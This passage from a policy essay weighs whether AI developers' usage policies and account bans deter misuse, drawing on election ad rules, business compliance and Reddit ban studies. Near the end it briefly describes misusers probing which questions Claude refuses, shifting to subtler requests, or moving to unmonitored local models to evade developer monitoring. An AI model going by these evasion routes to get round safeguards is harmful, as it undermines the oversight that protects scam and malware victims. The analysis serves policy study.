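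Even knowing which tool was used might not show whether an ad broke the rule. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids creating campaign messages at scale, choosing which voters should get which message, and sending personalised messages even if a person reviews them first. But a campaign is allowed to use ChatGPT to brainstorm slogans or draft a speech that a person will deliver. If a candidate's team gets a slogan from ChatGPT and has another company's model turn it into a video, the team may have followed the rule even though the ad contains ChatGPT's output.

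The growth in spending is also weak evidence about harm. Video models improved a great deal in those two years, and replacing a stock photograph of a wheat field with a generated one does not make an ad deceptive in any important way. A useful study would take a random sample of deceptive ads, find out which tool made each one, and ask the campaigns whether another developer had refused them first. It would find evidence of displacement if campaigns switched developers after a refusal, and of deterrence if they abandoned the ad.

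### Whether businesses change their plans

Usage policies ought to deter businesses more than criminals. A hospital that builds a product on one company's model has more to lose than a fraudster with a free account, and it employs lawyers to read the terms. Klyman expects companies to comply for reasons like these. But Klyman's study and Davidson and colleagues' comparison of five developers' terms both examined what developers wrote, not what customers did. Neither includes a survey of how many firms added a human reviewer, changed a product or abandoned one because of a usage policy, so the claim that the terms deter businesses is plausible but unmeasured.

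Some firms evidently read the terms, since Anthropic's 30-day retention rule caused trouble for many business customers and Cornelißen wrote a guide to the new policy for product teams. But a requirement for human review affects only firms that choose to comply, unlike data retention, which affects customers whether or not they follow the rules.

The known cases of enforcement against operators don't show whether use restrictions deter businesses. The makers of the Dean Phillips chatbot and the AI teddy bear had both launched their products before OpenAI cut them off. A deterred business would have dropped the idea privately, and outsiders wouldn't have known.

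Researchers could use Anthropic's new policy to measure this. Its disclosure rule now covers employers that write their own rejection letters, while OpenAI has no such rule. Researchers could collect rejection letters from before and after 12 November 2026 and compare employers whose hiring software uses Claude with those whose software uses an OpenAI model. If mentions of AI increased only in the first group, the clause would be the likely cause. The comparison wouldn't work where a law already requires disclosure, because employers in both groups should mention AI anyway. Researchers would also have to find out which model each employer uses, as with the election ads.

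### What bans on Reddit communities achieved

Social media researchers have measured the effects of bans much more carefully, because they can compare users' public posts before and after a ban. In 2020 the discussion site Reddit banned nearly 2,000 communities at once. *The Great Ban* (2024) followed about 17,000 people who had been active in the 15 most popular ones and found that 15.6% of them left Reddit. Among those who stayed, the toxicity of comments, as scored by a classifier, fell by 6.6% on average. But for about 5% of users, it rose by more than 70%.

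Some of that change might have happened without the ban. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) therefore compared the affected users with others over the same period. It estimated that toxicity fell by 4.1% on average, somewhat less than a simple before-and-after comparison indicated. The paper also notes that suitable comparison groups for such studies are hard to find.

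Reddit's bans of two hateful communities in 2015, r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown, had a larger effect. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) summarises a study by Chandrasekharan and colleagues, which found that many members left and that those who remained cut their hate speech by at least 80%. Part of r/fatpeoplehate moved to a rival site called Voat and carried on there. Part of a community devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory also moved to Voat, and it rebuilt more of its old connections than r/fatpeoplehate did.

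*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) studied two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted them. Both lost posts, active users and newcomers, but the members of r/The_Donald who moved showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. Only part of each community's activity therefore moved, and those who did move may have become more extreme. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) studied an attempt by several technology companies to force the harassment forum Kiwi Farms offline. The forum returned within weeks, with about half its former activity.

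These results support the idea that a ban can reduce harm even when some people get round it, but AI bans probably do less to limit what banned people can do. A Reddit community that moves to a new site loses much of its audience, and members who want to provoke opponents find fewer of them there. A fraudster who switches models can still reach the same victims, because they were never on the developer's platform. Reddit's most active users also cut their activity the most, whereas the resellers who run the most AI accounts routinely replace them.

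Reddit's bans also worked differently from an AI developer's account closures. Reddit closed forums but left most members' accounts open, so people could stay if they behaved better. Someone whose AI account is closed has no such choice. A warning or a limit on certain uses resembles the Reddit bans more closely, but developers haven't published what users do after receiving one. They could publish this, since they can see whether a warned customer stops asking for malware. They could also see whether the customer moves to subtler requests, at least if their classifiers can recognise those.

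### What restrictions cost

Restrictions also block useful work. The research on chikungunya that worried Anthropic could help someone design a vaccine, and the disease has no licensed treatment. Anthropic still restricts a wide range of biology in its recent models, and delaying a good vaccine by a month could do more harm than many successful scams. Verified access reduces this problem but helps newcomers less.

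Election rules also have a less obvious effect: they hurt poorly funded candidates more than well-funded ones when both obey them. OpenAI says it bans campaigning partly to give society more time to adapt to AI. But a well-funded senator can pay people to write a different email for each group of voters, while a first-time candidate for a school board may have only a volunteer and a ChatGPT subscription. OpenAI reduces this disadvantage by allowing both to use ChatGPT for research, planning and paperwork.

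Restrictions can also make everyone less safe by pushing people towards tools that the provider can't monitor. When the platform for life scientists sent its most sensitive questions elsewhere, Anthropic could no longer see them and had to infer the progress of the research from documents that Claude was editing. OpenAI only learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead because the user came back to have a report polished. If that user had switched entirely to a local copy of Qwen, the campaign would have continued without OpenAI knowing.

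This supports sometimes delaying a ban while investigators identify the people involved, but not leaving accounts open indefinitely, because every extra week would have given the Cambodian scammers more victims and the Malian consultant more working code. A developer could block the dangerous requests at once and keep the account open for a short, fixed period. That would work best against someone who doesn't yet know they are under suspicion, and worst against an operator who tests in advance which questions Claude will refuse.
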